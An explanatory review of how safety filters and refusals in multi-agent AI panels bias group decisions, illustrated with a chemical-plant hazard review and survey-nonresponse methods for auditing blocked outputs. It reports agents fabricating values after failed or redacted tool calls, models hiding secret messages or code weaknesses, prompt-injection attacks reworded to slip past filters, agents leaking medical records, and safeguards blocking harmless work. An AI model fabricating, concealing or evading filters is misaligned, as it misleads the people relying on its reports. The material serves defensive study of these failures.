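*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) suggests that newer models each have their own habits in handling risk. The researchers gave six models and 100 people three tasks: flying a drone in wind, deciding how urgently patients needed care, and investing. In each task, they recorded how risky the model or person judged the situation to be and, separately, how cautiously they then chose. This distinguishes a model that fails to identify a danger from one that identifies it and goes ahead anyway.

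Five of the six models kept the same order from most to least cautious in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Losing one model's answers could therefore shift a mixed panel's decisions in a fairly predictable direction, if the developer knows how cautious that model is compared with the others.

Sun and colleagues also found that the models covered a narrower range of attitudes than the people did, which they attribute to alignment training. They did not test that explanation, which would require comparing models before and after such training. Elsewhere they say that behaviour alone cannot reveal the cause. The difference in sample size also somewhat exaggerates the gap. If attitudes follow a bell curve, six people picked at random would span only about half the range of a hundred.

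### When the filter improves the decision

A safety filter rightly removes some outputs. Filtering out a false alarm, for example, can make a panel's judgment more accurate.

The plant's filtered mean of 0.05 is closer to the true risk than the full panel's 0.125 whenever that risk is below 0.0875, the midpoint between the two. By the plant's own rule, going ahead is right whenever the true risk is below 0.10. The case for the filter therefore depends on whether the three subagents that reported higher risk were wrong, and neither the filter nor the surviving reviews can show that.

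Filters catch many harmful prompts. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a single model without an outside filter answered 73.2% of 720 harmful prompts. When a filter called Jev checked the prompts first, the model answered 2.4%. Refusals of safe prompts also rose, from 1.2% to 10.8% of 250.

What this implies for a panel depends on how common harmful material is. Jev blocked 96.9% of the harmful prompts and 9.6% of the safe ones. If half of everything a panel handles is harmful, then 91% of the blocks are justified. If one item in a hundred is harmful, which seems more like a company's own reviewers at work, only about 9% are. (The safe prompts came from a test that deliberately uses alarming words, so ordinary office prompts would cause fewer false alarms. Hazard reviews, unfortunately, are full of alarming words.)

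### Answering only when enough subagents agree

A good rule for removing answers can also make the remaining ones more reliable. In *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*, Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025) ask many copies of one model the same question and accept an answer only if at least k copies give it. Otherwise, the ensemble reports no consensus.

In one test, a small Llama model had to extract facts from 500 heart-surgery reports, such as the severity of a leaking mitral valve. A single copy got that fact right 70% of the time. With a strict threshold, the panel was right on 93% of the reports it answered. On multiplication problems, a stricter threshold raised the panel's accuracy on the problems it answered from 61% to 88%.

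The gain comes entirely from answering fewer questions. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues prove that raising k, the number of copies that must agree, never increases the share of all questions a panel gets right. For example, suppose nine independent copies are each right 70% of the time, and any that are wrong give the same wrong answer. A simple majority is right on 90% of questions. If seven copies must agree, the panel answers only 47% of questions but is right on 99% of those.

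Agreement among copies doesn't protect against error when a question misleads most of them in the same way. Leaving aside scattered wrong answers, if more than half of the remaining copies make the same mistake, a larger panel is more likely to give that wrong answer. Shared evidence limits the accuracy of a human jury in the same way.

The study had no safety filter, but its rule of requiring a fixed number of votes can help panels that do. Suppose the plant needs seven votes out of nine to decide. If the full panel splits 5–4 in favor of halting, it has no consensus and passes the question to an engineer. If the filter blocks all five halt votes, the four remaining votes to proceed are still fewer than seven, so the engineer gets the question anyway. But if the program requires seven-ninths of the votes it receives, four out of four is enough and the plant goes ahead.

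The program should set the consensus threshold as a share of the subagents it asked. If the threshold is more than half of them, a filter that only deletes votes can prevent a consensus but cannot create or reverse one, because any option with enough surviving votes had at least as many before filtering. This guarantee fails if subagents soften their votes instead of losing them. It is also worthless if the company treats "no consensus" as permission to proceed.

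### Consensus sampling

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) takes the idea further and uses agreement among models as the test of safety, because no filter that inspects outputs can reliably detect every harmful one. For example, a model can hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking picture or a weakness in a long program. But a model that does this gives the doctored output a much higher probability than a safe model would.

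The method needs k models, an assumed number s of safe ones, and a maximum number of rounds R. It also needs to know the probability that each model gives to any output, which many commercial services do not fully reveal. In each round, the program picks a model at random, draws an output from it, and looks up the probability that every model would have given that output. It then accepts the output with probability

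(mean of the s smallest probabilities) / (mean of all k probabilities)

If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it abstains.

Suppose three models, with s = 2, give an output probabilities of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12. The two smallest average 0.09 and all three average 0.10, so the program accepts the output 90% of the time. If the probabilities are 0.001, 0.002 and 0.30, the program accepts it only about 1.5% of the time. The method doesn't require anyone to judge whether an output is harmful or to identify the bad model.

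Kalai and colleagues prove that, under any definition of unsafe, the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. In any one round, the chance of producing a given output is the mean of the s smallest probabilities the models assign to it. That mean cannot exceed the mean over any s models, including the s safest, and R rounds can multiply the chance by at most R.

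The price is abstention. Let Z be the chance that a single round accepts something, which is the mean of the s smallest probabilities, added up over all possible outputs. The program then abstains with probability

(1 − Z)^R

Z is large when the models tend to give the same outputs similar probabilities. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, the program abstains with probability at most 0.9^R, where R is the number of rounds. Getting this limit below 10% takes 22 rounds, and the upper bound on risk is then 22 times as high as with one round.

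Consensus sampling worked well in a test on images, under easy conditions. For each of 30 prompts, two sources were ordinary samples from an image model and the third hid a made-up credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would release a doctored picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling never released one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. But both ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the third source put all its probability on a single picture. With only 30 prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12%.

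Separately trained language models rarely give similar probabilities to the same long text, because small differences in style add up over many words. Kalai and colleagues regard this as the method's main weakness and suggest steering models towards a common style. Similar probabilities are much easier to get with short answers, such as "halt" or "proceed".

But with answers like these, the method can suppress a lone warning just as a filter does. Suppose three models would output "halt" with probabilities 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. Picking a model at random gives "halt" 40% of the time. With s = 2, consensus sampling gives "halt" in only 25% of the cases where it answers, because it largely ignores the one model that assigns "halt" a high probability. Kalai and colleagues accept this loss because a lone "genius" model could also be the malicious one. That is reasonable when the output itself is dangerous,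 as with hidden code. But a hazard review looks for dangers in the plant, and a company may prefer to see a warning even if only one model gives it.

Refusals by the models don't break the guarantee, because the program simply draws again. But this has the same selective effect as retrying a blocked subagent. Suppose the three models would say "halt" with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, but each refuses half the time when it would have said "halt". The share of "halt" among the program's answers falls from 79% to 65%, and with three rounds its abstention rate rises from about 3% to 19%.

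*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises the method for abstaining too much. In its simulations, consensus sampling abstained 72% to 83% of the time, and only 20% of runs ended with an answer from a safe model, even with safe models in the majority. A modified version that never abstains reached 83%. This comparison counts every abstention as a failure. Among the runs that did produce an answer, 72% of consensus sampling's answers came from safe models, so the real gap is much smaller. When the unsafe models worked together, however, the share among answers fell to about 9%, against 68% for the modified version. (An answer from an unsafe model need not be harmful, so these figures don't contradict the proof.)

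The modified version avoids abstaining by releasing an output it had earlier rejected. Its limit on risk therefore includes an extra term for these cases, and the paper treats that term as negligible. But these are exactly the cases in which the original method would have abstained, about three in four in these simulations. For a plant with an engineer on call, abstaining in those cases may be the better choice.

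### Experiments with the filter on and off

The most direct test would be to run the same panel on the same questions with its component filter on and off, then compare the decisions. A limited search found no experiment that does this. The closest ones switch safety mechanisms on and off but don't measure what the group decides.

*MAS-Guard* (2026) comes closest, because it tests multi-agent systems. Without protection, attacks on these systems succeeded 27.1% of the time. Safeguards around each agent reduced this to 7.8%, and adding checks on the topics of messages between agents reduced it to 5.1%. This is good evidence that component filters stop attacks, which the case for filtering depends on. The experiment also measured whether the agents remained useful, but a usefulness score doesn't show whether the group's conclusions were skewed.

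*AgentGuard* (2026) compared a single coding agent's behaviour with and without learned safeguards. Reviewers found 129 cases in which the safeguards prevented a harmful action and 32 in which they made things worse. In 100 of the 129, the agent still completed all its legitimate work. In seven of the 32, the safeguards led to a harmful action that the unprotected agent had not taken. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), which studied safeguards that predict the consequences of an agent's next action, also found inconsistent benefits.

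*Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) had groups of agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with either basic or heavy alignment, discuss an ethical dilemma and review code. The level of alignment changes how every agent behaves throughout the discussion, whereas a component filter deletes particular outputs, so a difference between the groups would not show how a filter affects a decision.

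## What happens when filtered messages feed other agents

The subagents in the panels so far worked in parallel, but in a chain, each agent uses the previous agent's message as evidence. Suppose one agent at the chemical plant reads the engineering files and sends a summary of the hazards to ten reviewers, who estimate the risk of a serious accident from the summary alone. Their estimates average 0.125 when they receive the full summary. If a filter removes the passage on how the reactor could overheat, all ten reviewers estimate about 0.03.

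As with softened outputs, the aggregator receives every estimate, but the mean has fallen by 0.095. The reviewers also agree closely, so a check for disagreement finds nothing. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 13 risks that arise when AI agents share office work, lists both parts of this problem: "incomplete evidence transfer" between agents, and "false corroboration from shared provenance", where agents seem to confirm one another but rely on the same source.

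How far the damage from a filtered message spreads depends on how the next agent handles the gap. It can stop, report that something is missing, or fill the gap with a guess that later agents mistake for evidence.

### Stopping, reporting or guessing

Some programs stop the agent when a refusal or content-filter event occurs. The program in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which tests security agents, ends an attempt at the first such event it detects and scores whatever the agent has produced by then. This keeps guesses out of later steps, but on one of the two tests the main score counts a refused attempt as an ordinary failure, and only a separate refusal count shows the cause.

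If the agent carries on, its behaviour depends heavily on what the gap looks like. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 27 multi-step tasks involving files, databases and web services. At a fixed point in each task, they replaced the data the agent had requested with a partial result, an empty result or a statement that the data were unavailable.

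| What the agent received | Correct answer | Invented answer | Admitted failure or gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| Explicit denial | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

*ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety filter that checks text as it moves between agents. When the filter blocks a message, it forwards an empty string or ends that branch of the work. When a message is borderline, it forwards only the first two sentences. A hazard summary might describe the reactor in its first two sentences and the fault in its third, in which case the next agent would receive no mention of the fault.

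The explicit denial hardly changed how often agents admitted failure. It mostly led them to look for the data elsewhere, which worked because every task had a second route to the answer. The plant's reviewers have only the summary, so their situation is closer to the runs in which the operating system refused access to a file and agents rarely found a way around the refusal. Agents admitted failure or gave no answer in 78.1% of these runs, but still invented an answer in 15.3%.

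Partial data are worse than a denied file because they look complete. One agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of 32,000, when the true figure was 48,750. Telling agents never to invent values reduced invented answers from 15% to 6% when a file was denied. It didn't help when data were truncated (38% before and 40% after), since an agent that hasn't detected the gap has no reason to apply the instruction.

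A filter's status code matters as much as its text. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up single values, such as an account balance, with tools that always failed. They called an answer dishonest if it asserted a value the tool hadn't supplied or gave a false reason for declining. When the tool reported an error, the model gave no dishonest answers. When the tool reported success but had replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", 45.3% of answers were dishonest. (This includes answers that repeated the unusable text as if it were the value, which would fool fewer people than an invented balance.)

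An empty result poses a different danger because an agent can mistake it for a finding. *SilentProbe* (2026) examined 94 runs in which an agent's last query to a data service returned no rows. In 41% of them the agent gave the user a false negative, in 28% it did so without hedging, and in 12% it made up a figure. Agents tried a different search term in only 11 runs, and none of those recovered the data. At the plant, the equivalent false negative would be a report that the reactor has no overheating hazard.

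### The search tool that refuses

*Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) is the most direct test of an explicit refusal. A search tool normally returns its best matches even if none is relevant. The researchers took 557 questions from two public datasets and an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages, then removed the passages that could answer the questions. They ran each question with the ordinary tool and with one that returned a short refusal, saying that it had found no reliable results and that the index might lack the information. They did not tell the agents that the tool could refuse.

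| Agent | "Unknown", ordinary tool | "Unknown", refusing tool | Wrong, ordinary tool | Wrong, refusing tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 94% | 82% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | over 99% | 62% | under 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 57% | 50% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 3% | 41% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 4% | 51% | 47% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | 1% | 96% | 94% |

(These are averages over the two datasets. "Unknown" includes similar answers.)

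For the two Qwen models and Haiku combined, the refusal raised abstention from 24.4% to 83.7% and cut wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. It had little effect on the other three models. Search-R1, a small model whose training rewarded only exact answers, searched more often and then answered anyway. In 72% of its wrong answers after a refusal, its reasoning included a finding it had never received. Sonnet and Opus answered from memory and were right on 39% of the questions. A system prompt instruction to answer "unknown" without evidence worked better on them, but raised their abstention only to 17.3%.

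For the three agents that complied, the abstention rate depended on the wording. It was about 79% with either a bare code or an empty list, 83.7% with the explanation, and 92.5% when the explanation also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown". It was only 29.2% when a warning appeared above the usual irrelevant passages.

The empty list did much better here than in *SilentProbe*, perhaps because the questions were different. An agent that finds no rows when asked how many there are can answer "none", but it can't answer "nobody" when asked who wrote a book. A request to list a reactor's hazards is more like asking how many there are, so an empty message seems a poor way to tell a hazard reviewer that a filter blocked something.

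The experiment is evidence that, when a safety filter blocks a message, a plain statement in place of the missing evidence can stop some agents from guessing. It also suggests that developers have to test this for each model, since Opus, the most accurate model in the test, was among those that ignored the refusal.

Blocks by a safety filter are easier to report than unanswerable questions in a search tool, because the program doesn't need a detector to find them and can report every one. The experimenters' search tool refused at the right times because they knew which questions were unanswerable. When they used a simple detector based on match scores instead, the tool refused on only 16% of the unanswerable questions in one dataset and 37% in the other.

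But in this experiment "unknown" was the right answer, because the evidence was absent. After a safety block, the evidence exists but the filter has withheld it. If the ten reviewers all answer "unknown", they avoid a false estimate of 0.03 but still don't know that the reactor can overheat. The wording would also have to change, because a message that the files may lack the information would be false and would encourage the reviewers to think there was nothing to find.

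The experiment also doesn't show how agents react when told that a filter withheld something on safety grounds. They might report the gap, or treat the whole subject as off limits and refuse as well. A model that falls back on memory would do worse at the plant than on Wikipedia questions, because it has no memory of this reactor and could only guess from what it knows about reactors in general.

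### Filtering between agents or only at the end

A developer can avoid losing evidence between agents by checking only the final output. *AgentDoG 1.5* describes such a design, in which the program holds the draft reply until the guard model has checked it, then releases or replaces it. If the plant's report recommends a halt but explains too precisely how the reactor could overheat, the guard replaces the report, and the managers can see that they have no recommendation. If a filter instead cuts those details from the earlier summary, the managers get a reassuring report that passes every later check.

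A final check comes too late, however, to prevent harm that occurs before the final output. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how often agents exposed private data in health, finance, legal and corporate tasks. Final outputs leaked data in 27.2% of runs, but messages between agents did so in 68.8%. When shared memory was also counted, 68.9% of runs had at least one leak. A check on final outputs alone would have missed about three-fifths of these runs. In one healthcare system, a scheduling agent sent the user an appointment confirmation that leaked nothing, after passing the patient's complete medical record to another agent.

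The standard was strict because it counted any internal sharing beyond what the task required as a leak, and the models were from the GPT-4o generation. Even so, no check on the appointment confirmation could have kept the medical record from the second agent.

The attacks a filter catches depend on where it is placed. Hossain and colleagues placed the same filter at six points, from the user's request to the combined answers of the worker agents. With no filters, malicious instructions in the user's request succeeded 80% of the time on one small open model and 77% on another. With all six, the rates fell to 3% and 10%. When only the filter on the user's request was removed, they rose back to 73% and 77%. The filter on tool results stopped all 30 attacks hidden in those results on each of five models. The filter on the combined answers blocked nothing at its normal setting. Attacks reworded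 to avoid the filter's list of phrases succeeded about as often as before.

An attack rate also may not show how much text the filters remove. The small Llama model followed none of 90 attacks through tools and memory, with or without Hossain and colleagues' filters, but the filters withheld text in all 90 filtered runs, including any legitimate content that came with the attack. A near-zero effect for a whole pipeline can also result from component effects that cancel out, as when a planning agent refuses more requests but the agent that carries out its plans becomes more compliant.

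A blocked message can make an authorised task fail, as one execution trace in *MAS-Guard* shows. A user asked for the departments of the employees with the five highest ID numbers and authorised an email to the company's audit address. The database agent found the departments, but a rival guard model, *AgentDoG 1.5*, blocked the internal message that carried them. The notification agent sent the email anyway, saying that the data were unavailable. The agent reported the gap honestly, but a program that only checked whether an email had gone out would have recorded a success.

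The researchers picked this trace because the guards behaved differently on it, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen. Their wider results give some idea. On 500 harmless or authorised tasks of this type, the agents completed 65.2% without a guard, 31.0% with *AgentDoG 1.5* and 61.6% with *MAS-Guard*, though these drops reflect everything each guard did, including blocking tool calls. *MAS-Guard* let the email through partly because it checks messages against written descriptions of each agent's role. In another trace, though, it blocked a document request that contained only permitted information.

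The legitimate task can go unfinished whether a guard blocks an attack early or late. In a third trace, someone had added an instruction to steal a researcher's identity to a request for a summary of quantum-computing research. *MAS-Guard* blocked the request before the agent made a plan, so the run ended with no research done. A different guard let the request through and blocked the theft when the agent tried it, but by then the agent had dropped the research and never returned to it. Both runs count as successful defences even though neither produced the requested summary.

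The safeguards in *AgentGuard* are extra instructions to the coding agent and don't intercept messages, but reviewers still found this kind of loss. In 55 of 300 runs, the safeguards kept the agent from doing harmless work that it could still have done, and in 26 of these they prevented no harm. Every task contained a deliberately troublesome step, so ordinary work would probably suffer less. According to the paper, the main remaining problem is getting the agent to carry on safely after a safeguard takes effect.

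### Reporting a refusal usefully

To continue, the next agent needs to know which part of the work is missing and why. *EARS* (Xie, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes one way of providing this information, called *explanatory abstention*, in a Shopify assistant where a coordinating model passes merchants' questions to smaller specialised subagents. A subagent that cannot handle a request returns one of four categories (ambiguous question, missing information, unsupported function or wrong agent) and a short reason.

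One merchant asked for male customers between 30 and 50 years old. The original subagent searched the customer tags for those words and found nothing, so the assistant told the merchant it had found no such customers. The retrained subagent replied that gender and age filters were unavailable. The assistant could then explain this and suggest criteria the system supported, such as purchases or location.

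Those filters were unavailable for privacy and compliance reasons, so this is the closest example to a safety refusal. None of the four categories covers safety refusals.

Retraining the subagents to abstain in this way raised the share of correct responses from 68.5% to 78.9%. Listing the categories in the prompt without retraining raised it only to 70.5%. When experts rated whole sessions, success rose from 71.5% to 84%. The gain came almost entirely from the subagent that groups customers, where abstaining was the right response to about 24% of requests. The retrained subagents still failed to abstain in about 30% of the cases where experts thought they should.

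A much simpler measure worked well for failed tools. Sethi and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt that required the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" as a retrieval status before answering, and dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. None of the nine agent frameworks they examined included instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails, so developers have to add their own.

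A coordinator also has to act on the report. In *Kaer* (2026), an agent that cannot finish a subtask names the conditions that stopped it, and the coordinator makes a new plan. But the coordinator doesn't assess the agents' outputs, so if an agent fills a gap with a guess and presents the subtask as finished, the guess goes straight to the agents that depend on it.

A model that refuses a request can explain why, but when a classifier deletes a finished answer, the model that wrote it may get no signal that this happened. The calling program then has to report the deletion, using the stop reason and any category the provider supplies. A model's own explanation also needs checking against these records. In about 2% of answers under a neutral prompt, Sethi and colleagues' model wrongly attributed a tool failure to a policy or a lack of capability. A coordinator that relied on such an explanation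 could mistake a technical fault for a safety warning.

At the plant, a useful report would show that the agent wrote the section on overheating but a chemical-weapons classifier withheld it, and that the sections on pumps and wiring are complete. It would include instructions for the reviewers to treat overheating as not assessed and to give no overall estimate that silently leaves it out. The coordinator shouldn't ask the first agent for a milder summary, since that would favour reassuring versions, just as retrying a blocked review does. It could instead send the withheld section to an engineer who is allowed to read it.

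## Measuring the bias by inspecting blocked outputs

An engineer who reads one withheld section learns what the filter removed from one report. The plant can estimate how far the filter moves its decisions in general if authorised reviewers read a random sample of blocked outputs. Most developers will start with the log of which calls returned an answer, which takes less work to check.

### What a log can show

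A useful log has a row for every call, including those that returned nothing, and records the subagent, model, topic, time, attempt number and outcome. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* sorts outcomes into four non-overlapping categories: the model answered, the model refused, the filter blocked the prompt, or the filter blocked the answer. It finds refusals by searching for 14 set phrases, so a refusal worded differently could be miscounted as an answer. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), an audit of whether models follow their own stated safety policies, counts a prompt blocked by Azure's filter as a model refusal, but flags it separately so that readers can tell the two apart.

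With such a log, a developer can calculate block rates by model, topic or wording. *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark that embeds its questions in stories, gave each model 600 attempts. Content filters blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of them, Claude Fable 5 on 206 and GPT-6 Astra on none. Claude Opus 5 refused all 120 puzzles written in a formal style but accepted some of those written in prose. Rankings that counted every refusal as a wrong answer would not show these patterns.

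A refusal rate can rise because the prompts change, even if the filter doesn't. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, analysed public logs of chatbot conversations in which one fixed version of GPT-4 Turbo refused 8.4% of risky prompts in November 2023 and 25.4% in March 2024. Kireyev's model predicted refusals almost as well from the content of the prompts alone as it did with the date added, so most of the rise probably came from changes in what people were asking.

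On the 14 attempts that got through, Claude Fable 5.1 scored between 0.91 and 1.00, and several of these puzzles were among the hardest in the benchmark. The model can therefore solve such puzzles, but these scores are very weak evidence of how it would have scored on the other 585.

### Why the log cannot settle the cause

The plant's seven surviving estimates would look the same whether the three blocked ones were high or ordinary. A cleverer analysis of the log can't distinguish these cases, as Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*.

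Suppose an analyst fits a model in which the filter is more likely to block high estimates, and it matches the plant's log perfectly. The model describes the surviving estimates, the share of outputs blocked, and the blocked estimates. The analyst can check the first two against the log, but not the third. Molenberghs and colleagues keep the first two and replace the third with the description that would hold if the missingness were ignorable. The new model fits the log exactly as well but predicts different missing values. Since this works for any nonignorable model, a good fit is never evidence that the filter selects by content.

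Houseman's *Statistical Treatment of the Nonresponse Problem* describes a shortcut that survey researchers tried. They compared early and late replies to mailed questionnaires, hoping that late repliers would resemble the people who never replied. In some surveys the early and late replies were about the same, but the bias was still substantial. A developer who compares outputs that passed on the first attempt with outputs that passed on a retry could likewise find little difference despite substantial bias.

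Outside information can sometimes distinguish between explanations that fit the observed data equally well. *Missing at Random or Not* (Duan, 2020) presents a test that uses an instrumental variable, which is roughly a recorded factor linked either to what the answers contain or to whether they go missing, with no direct effect on the other. A developer whose filter has an adjustable threshold can create such a factor by randomizing the threshold for each run, since it affects which outputs survive but not what the subagents write.

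At the plant, a strict setting that blocks the three highest estimates leaves a mean of 0.05, while a lenient one that blocks only the 0.40 estimate leaves a mean of 0.094. If the filter ignored content, the two settings would give the same mean over many runs. This comparison, which is much simpler than Duan's test, gives no information about outputs that both settings block, such as the 0.40 estimate.

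According to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), when two or more recorded items have gaps, the data can also contradict a strict version of the missing-at-random assumption, but they can never confirm it.

### Auditing a random sample of blocks

In 1946, the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz published a method for correcting for nonresponse in surveys. They posted a questionnaire to everyone in a sample, waited for the deadline, and then interviewed a random subsample of the people who hadn't replied. Each person interviewed represented several others who hadn't replied.

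For a panel, the filter's blocks take the place of the unanswered letters. Let n be the number of outputs, of which n_s survive and n_b are blocked. An authorised reviewer opens a random sample of the blocked outputs and records each one's estimate. The estimated full-panel mean is

(n_s · mean of survivors + n_b · mean of audited blocks) / n

The plant's seven survivors add up to 0.35. If a reviewer opens one of the three blocked reviews, there are three equally likely results.

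| Estimate in the audited review | Calculation | Estimated full-panel mean | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | (0.35 + 3 × 0.20) / 10 | 0.095 | Go ahead |
| 0.30 | (0.35 + 3 × 0.30) / 10 | 0.125 | Halt |
| 0.40 | (0.35 + 3 × 0.40) / 10 | 0.155 | Halt |

The three results average 0.125, the true mean of the full panel. This holds whatever made the filter block those reviews, because the plant chose at random which one to open. The method therefore doesn't require knowing why the filter blocks what it does, which is its great advantage over methods that use only the log.

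Still, in one case out of three the plant would go ahead by mistake. An audit adds random error of its own, and Aubry and Guillemain (2019), in *Attenuating the nonresponse bias in hunting bag surveys*, give the formula. Leaving out the part that comes from sampling hunters in the first place, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) · (1/ν − 1) · w · S²

where ν is the share of blocked outputs that reviewers open, w is the share of all outputs that the filter blocks, and S² is the variance of the blocked estimates. For the plant's single decision this gives a standard error of 0.024, which is as large as the gap between 0.125 and the threshold.

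Auditing a sample of blocked estimates works much better over a year than for a single decision. Suppose the plant collects 10,000 estimates in a year and the filter blocks 3,000 of them, which have a standard deviation of 0.1. Opening 300 of the blocked estimates gives a standard error of about 0.002 for the year's average, and opening only 30 gives about 0.005. Either sample is large enough to easily detect a bias of 0.075. A small audit is therefore a good way to find out whether the filter is a problem, but it does little to correct today's decision. If that decision matters enough, reviewers should open all three blocked estimates.

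The same method works for votes. If the nine-agent panel loses two of its five halt votes, the log shows three votes to halt and four to proceed. A reviewer who opens one of the two blocked votes finds a vote to halt, counts it twice to represent both, and recovers the original 5–4 result. The method only works for numbers and votes. If a model is synthesising written reviews, it would still be missing the text of any review that nobody opened.

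### How much an audit can change

A large HIV programme in Zambia had the same problem as the plant. Its records showed few deaths because patients who died at home stopped coming to the clinic. Holmes, Sikazwe and colleagues (2018), in *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment*, took the records of 165,464 patients, of whom 28,111 had disappeared from care. They sent health workers to look for a random sample of 2,892 of the missing patients, and about 17% of those traced had died. Weighting these deaths to represent all the missing patients raised the estimated two-year mortality from 1.9% to 7.0%. At one clinic, the corrected rate was 23 times the original.

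The health workers could not find out what had happened to a quarter of the sample, so the share of missing patients who had died could be anywhere from roughly 13% to 38%. Even the low end is far above the 1% of all patients whom the programme had recorded as dead, so the conclusion stands, though the exact figure is not very reliable.

Other missing groups turn out to be fairly ordinary. *Correcting mortality estimates among children and youth on antiretroviral therapy* covers young patients in southern Africa, where 13.4% of the lost patients whom tracers found had died, compared with 12.6% of those still in care. In a separate group in South Africa's Western Cape, researchers found lost patients by linking health records, and those patients had died less often than those still in care. The two groups differed in age, country and how researchers found the lost patients, so the reversal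 has more than one possible cause. Similarly, a panel's developer shouldn't assume the blocked outputs are alarming before anyone has read some.

Surveys with less at stake also use this method routinely. In the 2004 General Social Survey, an American opinion survey, the organisers stopped pursuing half of the 2,171 people who had neither answered nor given a final refusal, and concentrated on the other half. Smith (2006) reports in *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey* that the people who responded to this effort had higher incomes and were more often graduates, Catholics and Democrats than the early respondents, but did not differ significantly by gender or race. An audit can similarly find that a filter shifts a panel's answers to one question but not another.

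### Keeping the text contained

Auditing requires someone to read text that the filter blocked for a reason. The plant can limit the danger by keeping blocked reviews in a restricted store, letting only cleared auditors open them, and releasing only one value, such as the probability of an accident or the vote to halt. A saboteur could do almost nothing with a probability but might be able to use an auditor's written summary, so the audit form shouldn't have a comments box.

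If the subagents put their estimates in a separate field, a program can copy that field from every blocked review. The plant then recovers the exact mean of 0.125 with almost no effort, and nobody has to read the reviews. But the filter may have blocked some reviews because a malicious document took control of the subagent, in which case the estimate comes from the attacker. A human auditor can mark such cases, so a sample is still worth reading.

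Audits mainly take up human time. At ten minutes each, 300 audits take 50 hours and 30 take five. In business surveys, each further attempt to reach a large company usually costs more than the last, according to *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*, whereas a blocked output needs only one reading. But cleared chemists are scarcer than interviewers. Smith also points out that a lower sampling rate gives each recovered case more weight, which reduces the effective sample size.

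Reviewers also have to inspect every output in their sample. Aubry and Guillemain studied surveys of how many animals hunters kill, where people who shot nothing tend not to reply. The estimate is unbiased only if interviewers reach everyone in the subsample of nonrespondents, and from their simulations they recommend reaching at least 90%. One earlier hunting survey reached 75%. A tired reviewer can skip the longest blocked outputs, which may contain the most detailed warnings. Holmes and colleagues put the names in random order and released them in batches of 25, which kept the sample random. A plant could queue its blocked outputs the same way.

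A more serious limit is that there is often no blocked output to inspect. Input blocks and refusals produce no review, and commercial providers usually withhold what their output classifiers block. The Hansen–Hurwitz method therefore works mainly for output filters that the developer controls. For those filters, the developer can also run a contained test in which the filter labels outputs without removing them, which gives both the filtered and the full result for every decision.

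### Choosing which blocks to open

A developer who can audit only a few dozen blocked outputs may want to choose them strategically. *An integrated approach to test for missing not at random* (Noonan, Adediran and colleagues, 2022) describes how to do this. Its test combines the surviving values with the recovered ones and fits a regression to predict whether each value was originally missing. If the value itself still helps to predict this once the regression accounts for the recorded facts, the missingness is nonignorable.

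A small random audit may be spread too thinly over all topics for the test to detect anything. Noonan and colleagues instead choose a range of the recorded facts where the test will be most powerful, and sample at random within it. If the model of missingness is a logistic regression, this restriction changes only the intercept, not the coefficient on the value. With other common regression models, the analyst must first discard some of the surviving data.

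The plant might, for example, audit only reviews about reactive chemicals. This could be the quickest way to learn whether the filter selects by content in those reviews, but it can't measure the filter's average effect on all decisions, because blocked reviews about pumps had no chance of being audited.

The plant would do better to decide in advance to report the audited estimate than to run the test first and use that estimate only if the test finds a problem. *Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022) considers the test-first approach for health records and warns that the usual standard errors then ignore the uncertainty in the choice of estimate, so the final inference is generally invalid.

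### When surviving scores change their meaning

An audit recovers the missing estimates, but filtering can also make the remaining ones misleading. An estimate of 0.10 is *calibrated* if about 10% of the changes that receive it cause an accident. Somani and colleagues measured calibration before and after the filters in the Microsoft advertising system described earlier. The system's relevance labels follow a fixed rubric and don't depend on whether an advertisement was shown, so they could also check the estimates for advertisements the filters removed.

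They sorted the advertisements into 50 groups by score and averaged the absolute difference between each group's average score and its actual relevance. In the two regions they studied, this error was 1.56 and 1.85 percentage points in the model's direct output. After filtering, just before the auction that decides which advertisements appear, it was 7.84 and 8.09 percentage points with the same model.

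To find the cause, they split the average gap. For each score group b, let r_b be the average of relevance minus score before the filter, and r′_b the same average among the survivors. Let p_b and p′_b be the group's share of all advertisements before and after. The survivors' average gap is then the sum of three terms:

- inherited error: Σ p_b · r_b
- composition shift: Σ (p′_b − p_b) · r_b
- residual shift: Σ p′_b · (r′_b − r_b)

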